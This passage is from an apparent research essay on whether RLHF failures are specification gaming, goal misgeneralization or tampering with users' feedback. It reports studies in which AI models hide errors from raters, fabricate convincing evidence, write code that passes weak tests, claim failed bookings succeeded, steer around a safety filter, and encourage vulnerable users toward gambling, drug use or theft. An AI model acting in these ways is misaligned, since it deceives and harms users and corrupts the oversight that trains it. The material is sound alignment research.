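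Experiments support the claim that a repair at one stage does not replace a repair at another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes models that were taught a set of principles, including never gaming an evaluation, and then trained in coding environments where cheating earned reward. The same training raised an ordinary model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%, and the models taught the principles learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward the principles during this training did not reduce the cheating. The principles did have some lasting effect, since these models still cheated less than the ordinary one on short writing tasks unlike the coding problems.

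The retraining in Anthropic's curriculum experiment is harder to interpret because it may have weakened a disposition to pursue reward, or it may have taught the model that flattery was no longer rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior can change what a model believes about its grader without changing its preferences. The tampering that remained afterward is consistent with either possibility, so a repair's success does not always show which stage it repaired.

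The reply also applies only to stages that have occurred. A chatbot can flatter users because its reward favored agreement, even if it never learned a general goal of winning approval or interfered with anyone's feedback. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives evidence of a flawed reward but no evidence of a later stage. Calling that episode a combination of failures would require separate evidence that the model had learned such a goal or had changed how its users judged it.

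## Which rater errors make the feedback wrong

Developers have to decide whether the training feedback was correct before they can decide which stage to repair. If raters rewarded flattery, the failure began in the objective. If they rewarded only honest answers and the model still flatters people, it learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. Two people who agree about everything that happened can still classify the failure differently if they hold raters to different standards.

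The classification affects which remedies can work. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recommends that a system track its uncertainty about what people want instead of settling on one reading of their feedback. This helps when the ratings fit several goals, but not when they are systematically biased, because the system will still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

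### A standard for good feedback

DeepMind's 2022 review of accounts of AI catastrophe defines training feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as specification gaming only if some of the feedback on the training data falls short of this standard.

A competent, well-motivated chatbot would name the flaw in the business plan. Raters therefore give bad feedback when they give a thumbs-up for praise or a thumbs-down for naming the flaw.

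The standard covers only what the AI does, not why. A chatbot with hidden bad intentions might name the flaw only to keep its users' trust, and the thumbs-up it gets would still be good feedback. This is sensible because raters cannot see motives. If good feedback also had to penalize bad motives, every deceptive model would count as a failure of the feedback, never as a case of goal misgeneralization.

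The reviewers acknowledged that their standard is awkward because one wrong label in a huge dataset is enough to classify a failure as specification gaming, even if that label probably made no difference. Any large set of human ratings contains mistakes, so on a literal reading almost no failure of a model trained on them could be purely a failure of generalization.

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing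 the closest 30% nearly destroyed it.

Wrong labels can also cluster on one subject. Suppose one comparison in a thousand concerns a business plan, and each time raters wrongly choose the response that praises the plan. Only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, but they are all the feedback the model gets on business plans. A more informative test than the error rate is whether the model would have behaved differently if those labels had been right. Developers can run this test by correcting the labels and training again, which is expensive.

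### Feedback from people who see only part of the world

In the comments under the review, one reader argued that no feedback based on observation can meet the standard, because observations leave out most of the world. An AI can fake an observation or cause a disaster out of view, and the rater will see exactly what a well-motivated AI would have produced. Both AIs get the same reward, so the feedback does not reward *only* the good AI's outputs. The reader concluded that feedback can be adequate only relative to what an AI is able to do. For example, a camera may be enough to supervise a robot that cannot reach it.

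The person who replied agreed that it is too much to ask for a process that rewards good things and punishes bad things in every possible situation. They pointed instead to the weaker aim of a reward that captures everything the agent knows.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* illustrates the problem behind this aim with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The owner builds an AI to run the vault's security system, which is full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The owner sees a diamond and rewards the AI. That reward misses the weaker aim if the AI knew about the theft, but not if the picture fooled the AI too, because then the reward left out nothing that the AI knew.

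Under the weaker aim, the quality of feedback depends on the model as well as the rater. If neither the user nor the chatbot detects the flaw in the business plan, a thumbs-up for praising the plan is an honest mistake and still meets that aim. The same thumbs-up no longer meets it once a newer chatbot can detect the flaw.

Dragan, who was working on AI safety at Google DeepMind when she gave her talk, thinks advanced models will usually know what people would object to. The difficulty is getting that knowledge out of them and using it to decide what training rewards. In one of her examples, a model was asked about making people merely believe they were happy when really improving their lives would be very costly. It rejected the idea as fake when it had to explain its answer, but said yes when it had to answer only yes or no.

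Another participant in the discussion proposed classifying failures by behavior instead of by labels. Under this proposal, a failure is specification gaming if the AI already does things in training that people would think are bad, even if nobody noticed them at the time, and misgeneralization if the AI behaves well in training and badly later. A stray wrong label would not affect the classification. The first reader replied that any reward can be gamed unless we assume something about the AI's abilities, and the participant agreed.

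### A real case that stayed unresolved

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes a real example whose classification depends on what raters would have preferred. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded to the same question with a list of other questions.

Shah and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT mostly on innocuous questions. A model that always gives an informative answer earns the same reward on those questions as one that does so only when the answer is harmless. If that explains the advice, the feedback was correct and the model generalized badly.

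But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. So they might have preferred the advice on theft to a refusal, in which case the model did what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings for such answers were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case open.

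"Noisy" feedback could favor a reply, disfavor it or do neither. Suppose raters compared advice on theft with a refusal. If they split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both replies the same score, and the outcome depends on what the model learned from other questions. If 60% preferred the advice, it scores about 0.4 higher than the refusal, and training encourages it. If only 40% did, it scores about 0.4 lower, and the model gave the advice despite the lower reward. On a literal reading of DeepMind's standard, all three cases would be specification gaming, because some raters rewarded the advice.

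The raters may also have made no mistake. If they preferred the advice because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, the error was in the instructions.

### How different errors change the classification

Several different faults are called rater error, and they affect the classification differently. Sometimes a rater judges well but cannot see what happened. In an example from Dragan, a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant that has no tables left. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's name. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The user's values are fine and the rating is reasonable given what the user saw, but it rewards a break-in. This is an objective failure, because the developers based the reward on something that did not show how the assistant got the table. If the assistant also forged a confirmation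 to hide the break-in, it would be falsifying the rater's information, and the case would be closer to a channel failure.

Other raters can see the whole answer and still be unable to judge it. Dragan says she might prefer a convincing answer about neuroscience to a factual one because she doesn't know the facts. Showing her more of what the model did would not help. The resulting feedback is wrong by DeepMind's standard, because a competent AI would have given the factual answer. It is also wrong under the weaker aim unless the model shares the rater's false belief, because a model that knows better and repeats the falsehood gains from the rater's ignorance.

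Short-sightedness is a different kind of error, because the rater may be well informed. Someone who wants to overcome an addiction may still dislike a chatbot that advises against giving in today, and reward one that makes giving in easier. The rating accurately reflects how the person feels now but conflicts with what they want overall. Whether it is wrong depends on which of these the designers meant to serve. OpenAI took the longer view of GPT-4o only after releasing it. If the longer view is right, rewarding reactions in the moment is a flaw in the objective, even when every user reports those reactions honestly.

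A stable bias, such as a consistent preference for agreeable replies, makes the feedback wrong in a predictable direction. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe then applies, and the failure is in the objective. Stress could bias ratings in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this stress could carry over from one job to another, for instance if the same workers both label disturbing material and rank chatbot replies.

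Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm raters choose a comforting reply over a blunt one 40% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If half of the ratings come from strained raters, the comforting reply wins 55% of comparisons and the reward model learns to favor it, whereas with calm raters alone it would learn to favor the blunt one. Calling the combined feedback wrong assumes that the calm judgment is right. That seems reasonable when the strain comes from another job, but a person's mood can also be a good reason to want comfort.

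Even purely random errors can make a reward model rely more on a surface feature of replies, such as length. When Wu reversed half of the labels at random, which left no information in them, the reward model's scores were more closely related to the length of a reply than when the labels were intact.

The hardest case is a rater who wants praise. Suppose a user knows that their business plan is probably bad, understands what praise will and won't do, and asks for encouragement anyway. More information, more time or a better mood would not change the rating. A company that treats user satisfaction as its aim, as Han and colleagues did with the heart emoji, could say that a well-motivated chatbot would give the praise, so nothing has failed. A company that promises honest assessments would call the same praise an objective failure, although the rater made no error. Whoever applies DeepMind's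 standard has to decide which view of "well-motivated" to use.

Asking raters to explain their choices does not reliably distinguish real preferences from mistakes. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped choices, participants had to justify the choice the page showed them. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer as their choice, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant defended it as "specific and accurate information".

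### Sensible raters who reward concealment

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a rater sees only part of what a system does. It assumes that the rater has the right values. The rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the observation by the average value of those possibilities.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value it appears to have to the rater. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

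$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it increases both the average overestimation and the average apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation but also the average true value.

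In their main example, an assistant installs software and the user reads the log. A successful installation leaves a message, and a failed one normally leaves an error. The assistant can discard error messages, and a failed installation then leaves the same empty log as no attempt.

For illustration, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth +6, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant didn't try. The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.5.

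| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | +1 | +1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | +2.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on these ratings favors hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 4.5, an average of 2.25 over all attempts, compared with zero when the assistant shows its errors. If the rater thought that more than two-thirds of empty logs concealed a failure, an empty log would look worse than an error message, and training would no longer favor hiding errors. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and in their simulations the assistant's behavior switched at the predicted threshold.

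Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In another example from the paper, the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who takes the empty log to mean that the assistant did nothing will reward the assistant for producing long, detailed logs. These logs are accurate and correct the rater's mistake, but the user is worse off because they would prefer not to see them.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to go wrong in their setting. Suppose ordinary RLHF has unlimited comparisons, and each sequence of events always produces the same observations. If training picks a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't really best, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof rests on a simple identity:

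$$\text{average apparent value} = \text{average true value} + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The bars denote averages over the policy's behavior. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. Therefore $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger for the trained policy, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

If a rater knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the average true value. In the worked example, the rater's 25% could have been accurate before training, when most empty logs came from the assistant not trying. After training, every empty log conceals a failure. The rater holds the same belief and judges in the same way, but the belief is now badly wrong because the assistant has changed.

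Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see, but this may replace wrong feedback with feedback that fits several goals. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so the ratings only show the average value of the two kinds of success. A learned reward that puts a huge value on success with errors discarded could therefore match every rating. This resembles the problem behind goal misgeneralization, except that here the reward model has to settle on one of several goals. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad action, a version that accounted for the rater's limited view chose the best action in three. It failed in the fourth because the feedback was ambiguous in this way, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

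### Raters' errors can grow with training

Lang and colleagues modeled a rater mathematically. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well real people judged a model's work before and after reward training.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers as evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments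 and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Wen and colleagues trained one reading-comprehension model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar answers, and another on a reward learned from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

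| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. Wen and colleagues measured the increase in approval of wrong outputs only on questions where the earlier and later models were both wrong, so it is not a result of the trained models attempting different questions.

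The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

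The trained models made different kinds of mistakes from the earlier ones. The earlier reading model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which was easy to notice. The trained model argued more consistently, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and its faulty programs tended to pass them. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

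A rater's error rate can therefore rise without any change in the rater's skill, effort or standards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators miss 20% of crude mistakes and 70% of subtle ones. If 80% of a model's wrong programs contain crude mistakes, evaluators approve 30% of the wrong programs. If training reduces that share to 44%, they approve 48%. These two approval rates are close to the measured rates for programming.

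By DeepMind's standard, the feedback in the programming experiment was wrong from the start, because it rewarded faulty programs that passed two easy tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

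The experiment gives little reason to think that the models intended to mislead anyone. A detector based on a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model. That model may have learned to write faulty programs that pass simple tests without representing the people who would judge them, although a detector can also miss an intention that is there.

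Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and stopped after one round of training. They did not test whether experts or people with more time would have done better. A company that used these evaluators' judgments to train its next model would be starting with worse feedback than before. If it had measured their error rate on the earlier programming model, it would have expected 31%, but the rate on the trained model's programs was 46%.

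## When influence on a rater's judgment becomes tampering

Wen and colleagues' evaluators made more errors because the model's mistakes had become harder to spot, and nothing suggests that the evaluators' idea of a good answer had changed. In the business-plan example, reply 4 does seem to change the user's standard, by persuading the user to judge plans by their boldness. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is tampering if the designers had assumed that the chatbot would not change that standard. But we can also describe the same conversation, including every rating, without supposing that any standard changed.

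### One conversation, two models

Take again the chatbot that can either flatter the user for steady approval or argue for boldness, which pays off only after three arguments.

One way to model the user is with a standard that changes. It starts as profit and switches to boldness after the third argument. Another is with a single fixed way of rating replies that takes the whole conversation into account:

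$$\text{changing standard: } R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{fixed function: } R(h_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the reply at turn $t$, $\theta_t$ is the user's standard at that turn, and $h_t$ is everything said before it.

| Reply | Approval | If the standard changes | If the function is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.7 | Both standards reward it equally | Earlier turns make no difference to it |
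| First three arguments for boldness | 0.3 | The user is judging by profit | The user has heard fewer than three earlier arguments |
| Later arguments for boldness | 0.9 | The user is judging by boldness | The user has heard at least three |

Over ten replies, arguing for boldness throughout earns slightly more reward than flattery, and no mixture of the two does better. Both models assign the same rewards, so this is the best policy in both, and a complete record of the replies and ratings is consistent with either. In the first model, the chatbot has replaced the user's standard, which looks like tampering. In the second, it has exploited a standard that always rewarded boldness after enough argument, which looks like gaming.

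Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that such a redescription is always available. They model a person with a changeable "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Once the designers have chosen a rule for scoring a whole interaction, they can treat the history as part of the current situation, give the system no reward until the interaction ends, and then give it the score the rule assigns. Every possible history receives the same total reward as before, so the same policies are best in both descriptions.

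The proof assumes that someone has already chosen a scoring rule. In the table, the rule was to add up approvals as the user gave them. Suppose the designers instead scored every reply by the user's original standard, under which each argument for boldness is worth 0.3. Ten arguments would then earn 3.0, and flattery would win easily. We could write that rule as a fixed function too, so the redescription doesn't determine which rule the designers should choose.

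A model in which the user's standard changes also includes how the original user would have judged the later replies, which the ratings leave out. Carroll and colleagues think this information matters because people have preferences about times when they will think differently. For example, someone can object now to being manipulated later, even if they would be happy with it by then.

But even this fuller description may not show whether the influence was wrong. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while exposing him each time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman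 named Diana to exercise. She resents the nudges until she is energized, and then wants more. The two examples have the same structure and numbers, yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would accept what happens to Diana.

A critic could reply that the mathematics is the same only because it leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the descriptions are incomplete, but they doubt developers could get people to express everything relevant as numerical rewards.

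### Chatbots trained on exploitable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

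The conversations took place in four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the desire and sometimes advise on acting on it |
| Booking assistance | Replies that did not mention a booking error, which users could not see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
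| Action advice | Advice that led them to try something harmful, which the simulation made enjoyable in the short term | Leave out the risks, so that users took the harmful action far more often |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme positions |

Before this training, the model behaved well apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

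In those runs, every user was exploitable. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice, and gave the model notes on each user's character. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model still learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also use arbitrary cues. When the exploitable half of users liked red and the other half liked blue, it learned to target the ones who liked red. When its only cue was what users wrote during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

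Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark often barely moved, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

Two attempts to prevent the behavior had limited success. Mixing in public safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the benchmarks, so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the problem was solved.

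The other attempt used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

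Williams and colleagues had a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes also included plans to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, and in rare cases it included harmful motives without that justification. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its reply, so Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the model's intentions.

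The experiment shows what training can produce from such feedback, but provides little evidence of how often real users give it. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues called the rewards for harmful actions in the action-advice setting unrealistic. Harmful behavior also rose in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reused the settings and found that safety training could increase or decrease harmful behavior, depending on the environment's design.

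The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so they did not find out whether a chatbot would learn to reshape a user's standards slowly, as in reply 4.

### Why Williams and colleagues preferred "feedback gaming"

The existing term for manipulating users' feedback was "feedback tampering", from Everitt and colleagues. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues explained why they called their models' behavior "feedback gaming" instead. They thought "tampering" better suited manipulation with deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in someone's values. They also found it more natural to say that the models exploited a flaw in the users' reward than that the models modified it, though they granted that the mathematics allowed either description.

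Their choice fits the design of their experiment. Each simulated user was an unchanging language model, so its ratings were a fixed function of its instructions and the conversation. It retained nothing after the conversation ended, but a real user who has been talked into something may still believe it the next day.

The behaviors do not all fit one label equally well. A user who wanted encouragement to gamble, and got it, gave a thumbs-up by a standard they already had. A user who was falsely told that a booking had been made also kept their standard but applied it to false information, which Everitt and colleagues would class as input tampering, a kind of gaming. Talking a user out of a trip comes closest to changing the standard, because the user may stop wanting the ticket. The filter removed the lies but left a behavior that is arguably nearer to tampering with what the user wants.

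In a second version of her restaurant example, Dragan, a co-author of both papers, has the assistant persuade the user to want to eat somewhere else and get a thumbs-up. She lists this as wrong feedback and treats AI's influence on what people want over time as a further problem. But many such conversations could gradually change what someone wants, and she does not say how many it would take.

### Possible dividing lines

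Williams and colleagues suggest distinguishing influence by how long it lasts. Developers can ask the user again the next morning and get an answer by the original standard, but only if the user has gone back to judging plans by profit instead of boldness. Duration therefore determines whether the same person can correct an earlier rating, but not whether that rating was sound. A person misled for five minutes and a person converted for life may both click thumbs-up, and each click has the same effect on training. A lasting change can also be good. For example, a user who learns to check what each unit costs to deliver may remember to do so for years.

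Another possible line is between changing a user's values and changing their beliefs. The talk of boldness might convince the user that bold plans usually make more money, which is a belief, or that boldness is worth pursuing even at a loss, which is a value. Evidence that such plans fail should change the user's mind only in the first case. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only their beliefs have. But they point out that current methods for learning rewards mix beliefs, moods, biases and preferences, and that any attempt to separate them involves a judgment about what should count.

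Counting only changes to values as tampering would also leave out influence that ratings may fail to reveal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found that users gave them a higher share of thumbs-up than ordinary conversations. The share was still above the baseline when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below it when the transcript showed distorted value judgments or actions. People may not notice that they have acquired a false belief. But the researchers often identified the distorted judgments and actions by signs of regret, which may account for much of the drop. Distortions that users never regretted could be harder to find.

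A third approach is to check whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The made-up sales figures in reply 3 are clearly manipulation by this standard. The talk of boldness may not be, if the chatbot tells only true stories about founders who took wild risks and became rich. The user could check every story and still be misled, because the chatbot left out the founders who went bankrupt.

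The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That could cover the selective stories, since the user does not know that training favored whatever won approval. But it could also cover an honest reply favored by approval training, for the same reason. The other definition includes the word "deliberately", so it depends on the model's motives, which are much harder to establish than its effects on a rater.

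The same words can also count as support or manipulation depending on whose interests they serve. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent tells someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. If the agent gives the same advice mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules, it may be exploiting the person. Someone who reads only the message cannot tell whether it is support or exploitation. The paper concludes that current frameworks do not reliably separate support, persuasion and manipulation.

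*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* focuses on how the influence earns reward. It calls some features of the world, such as people's preferences, "delicate", meaning that a system may respond to them but should not use them as a means to reward. In its simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent can take a long detour or barge the person into a river. It may take the short path if the person happens to be out of the way, but it should not push them. Similarly, a chatbot could respond to a user's existing admiration for boldness, but it should not create that admiration to win approval.

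This matches a common idea of what is wrong with reply 4, but it also rules out some good teaching. Suppose a chatbot teaches its users about costs because informed users rate honest assessments higher. The chatbot has used their standards as a means to approval, although the users are better off and would probably say so.

Dragan suggests that the amount of persuasion matters. In teaching, for example, presenting the truth in a way that leads someone toward the right action can be good, but a great deal of persuasion is not. A reward model trained only on small amounts of persuasion may learn that persuasion is good without learning when it becomes bad. This explains how a chatbot might come to persuade too much, but it doesn't establish how much is too much, and the same three arguments for boldness may convince one user and bore another.

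Asking the person whether they endorse the influence seems more respectful than any of these tests, but the answer can depend on when we ask. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating what she likes and is truly content. By then she endorses the influence, though it might have horrified her at the start.

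Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF comes closest to asking raters afterwards, because they judge replies they have already read. A reply can then earn approval partly by changing the rater into someone who approves of it. Asking beforehand prevents this, but it lets the rater's earlier preferences permanently overrule later ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a man named Charlie who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept to those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

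### Influence as a departure from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues offer a definition of influence that does not require anyone to judge whether the change is good. They compare how a person's standards develop with the system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of the person's cognitive states over time, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

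$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

Suppose that over a year, 5% of founders would come to judge plans by boldness without the chatbot, and 30% would with it. The chatbot has then influenced founders, whether or not anything in training rewarded it for that. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include such side effects, but Everitt and colleagues' account of instrumental goals leaves them out.

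They also prove that some incentives appear once an interaction is long enough. Their result covers simple cases in which a person can hold one of two standards and can't return to the first after adopting the second. Changing the person becomes optimal in a long enough interaction if the system is scored on ratings as the person gives them and the second standard gives a higher long-run average reward than the system could get without changing the person. The talk of boldness follows this pattern, since it beats flattery over ten replies but not over five.

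A serious problem with using this definition as a test for tampering is that good teaching also departs from the baseline. If 10% of founders would have learned to check their costs unaided, and 60% learn to with the chatbot, its influence is larger than in the case of boldness. Carroll and colleagues do not present all influence as bad, and point out that influencing people may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A rule against any departure from the baseline would forbid both, and would leave people to make whatever mistakes they would have made anyway.

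The baseline is also hard to specify. A founder without this chatbot might ask a friend, use a competitor's chatbot or ask nobody, and each would lead to different standards. Carroll and colleagues treat one kind of content as the default for a recommender system, which must show people something, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

To separate good influence from bad, they consider combining the baseline with endorsement. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

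$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy $\pi$ would be expected to earn if the person judged all of it from state $\theta$. Teaching can pass this test if the founder welcomes it both before and after. The talk of boldness fails if the profit-minded founder would have preferred no chatbot.

The test's drawback is extreme caution. In the examples of Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes, so the test rules out the nudge to exercise as well as the conspiracy theories. It also counts the judgments people would hold in every state the system could put them in, including states that only manipulation would produce. A chatbot able to make people hate honest advice might therefore fail the test by giving them honest advice.

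### Whether better labels could fix the problem

Whether reply 4 is gaming or tampering matters most for what developers can expect from better feedback. If it games a fixed way of rating conversations, a better way could in principle remove its advantage. An investor who read the whole conversation could give the talk of boldness a low score and the warning about costs a high one.

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that falsify the input to their reward function. If some fixed policy reliably performs the task, then a reward function based on the full history can give reward only while the system follows that policy. They admit that this would rarely be useful in practice, since someone who could write down the policy could usually build it directly. It also does not generally solve tampering with the reward function itself, because the original function has no effect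 once it has been replaced.

Whether a chatbot's reply is a channel failure or an objective failure can therefore depend on whether the people who supply later labels are people it has changed. More ratings from changed users will not restore their old standard. Periodically relearning their preferences may not help either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a changed person may sincerely ask to stay that way. If the investor supplies the labels instead, the chatbot no longer gets any reward for changing the user, but the user still has a bad plan and is worse at judging the next one.

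A company could also use only labels that users gave before they first used the chatbot. The chatbot can't influence these labels, but they can still reward it for changing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, and he then finds that he hates the life. The labels correctly recorded what he wanted at the time, but following them changed what he wanted.

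Labels from outsiders avoid these difficulties only if the outsiders can recognize the influence. The filter in the booking experiment was an outsider, since no reply changed its standards. It caught the lies but often passed replies that steered the user away from the trip. Asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather is sensible when a storm is coming. In that experiment, the question was a way to avoid admitting that the booking had failed, and a judge could recognize this only by connecting the question to the error.

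## Whether models aim at approval or only repeat what was approved

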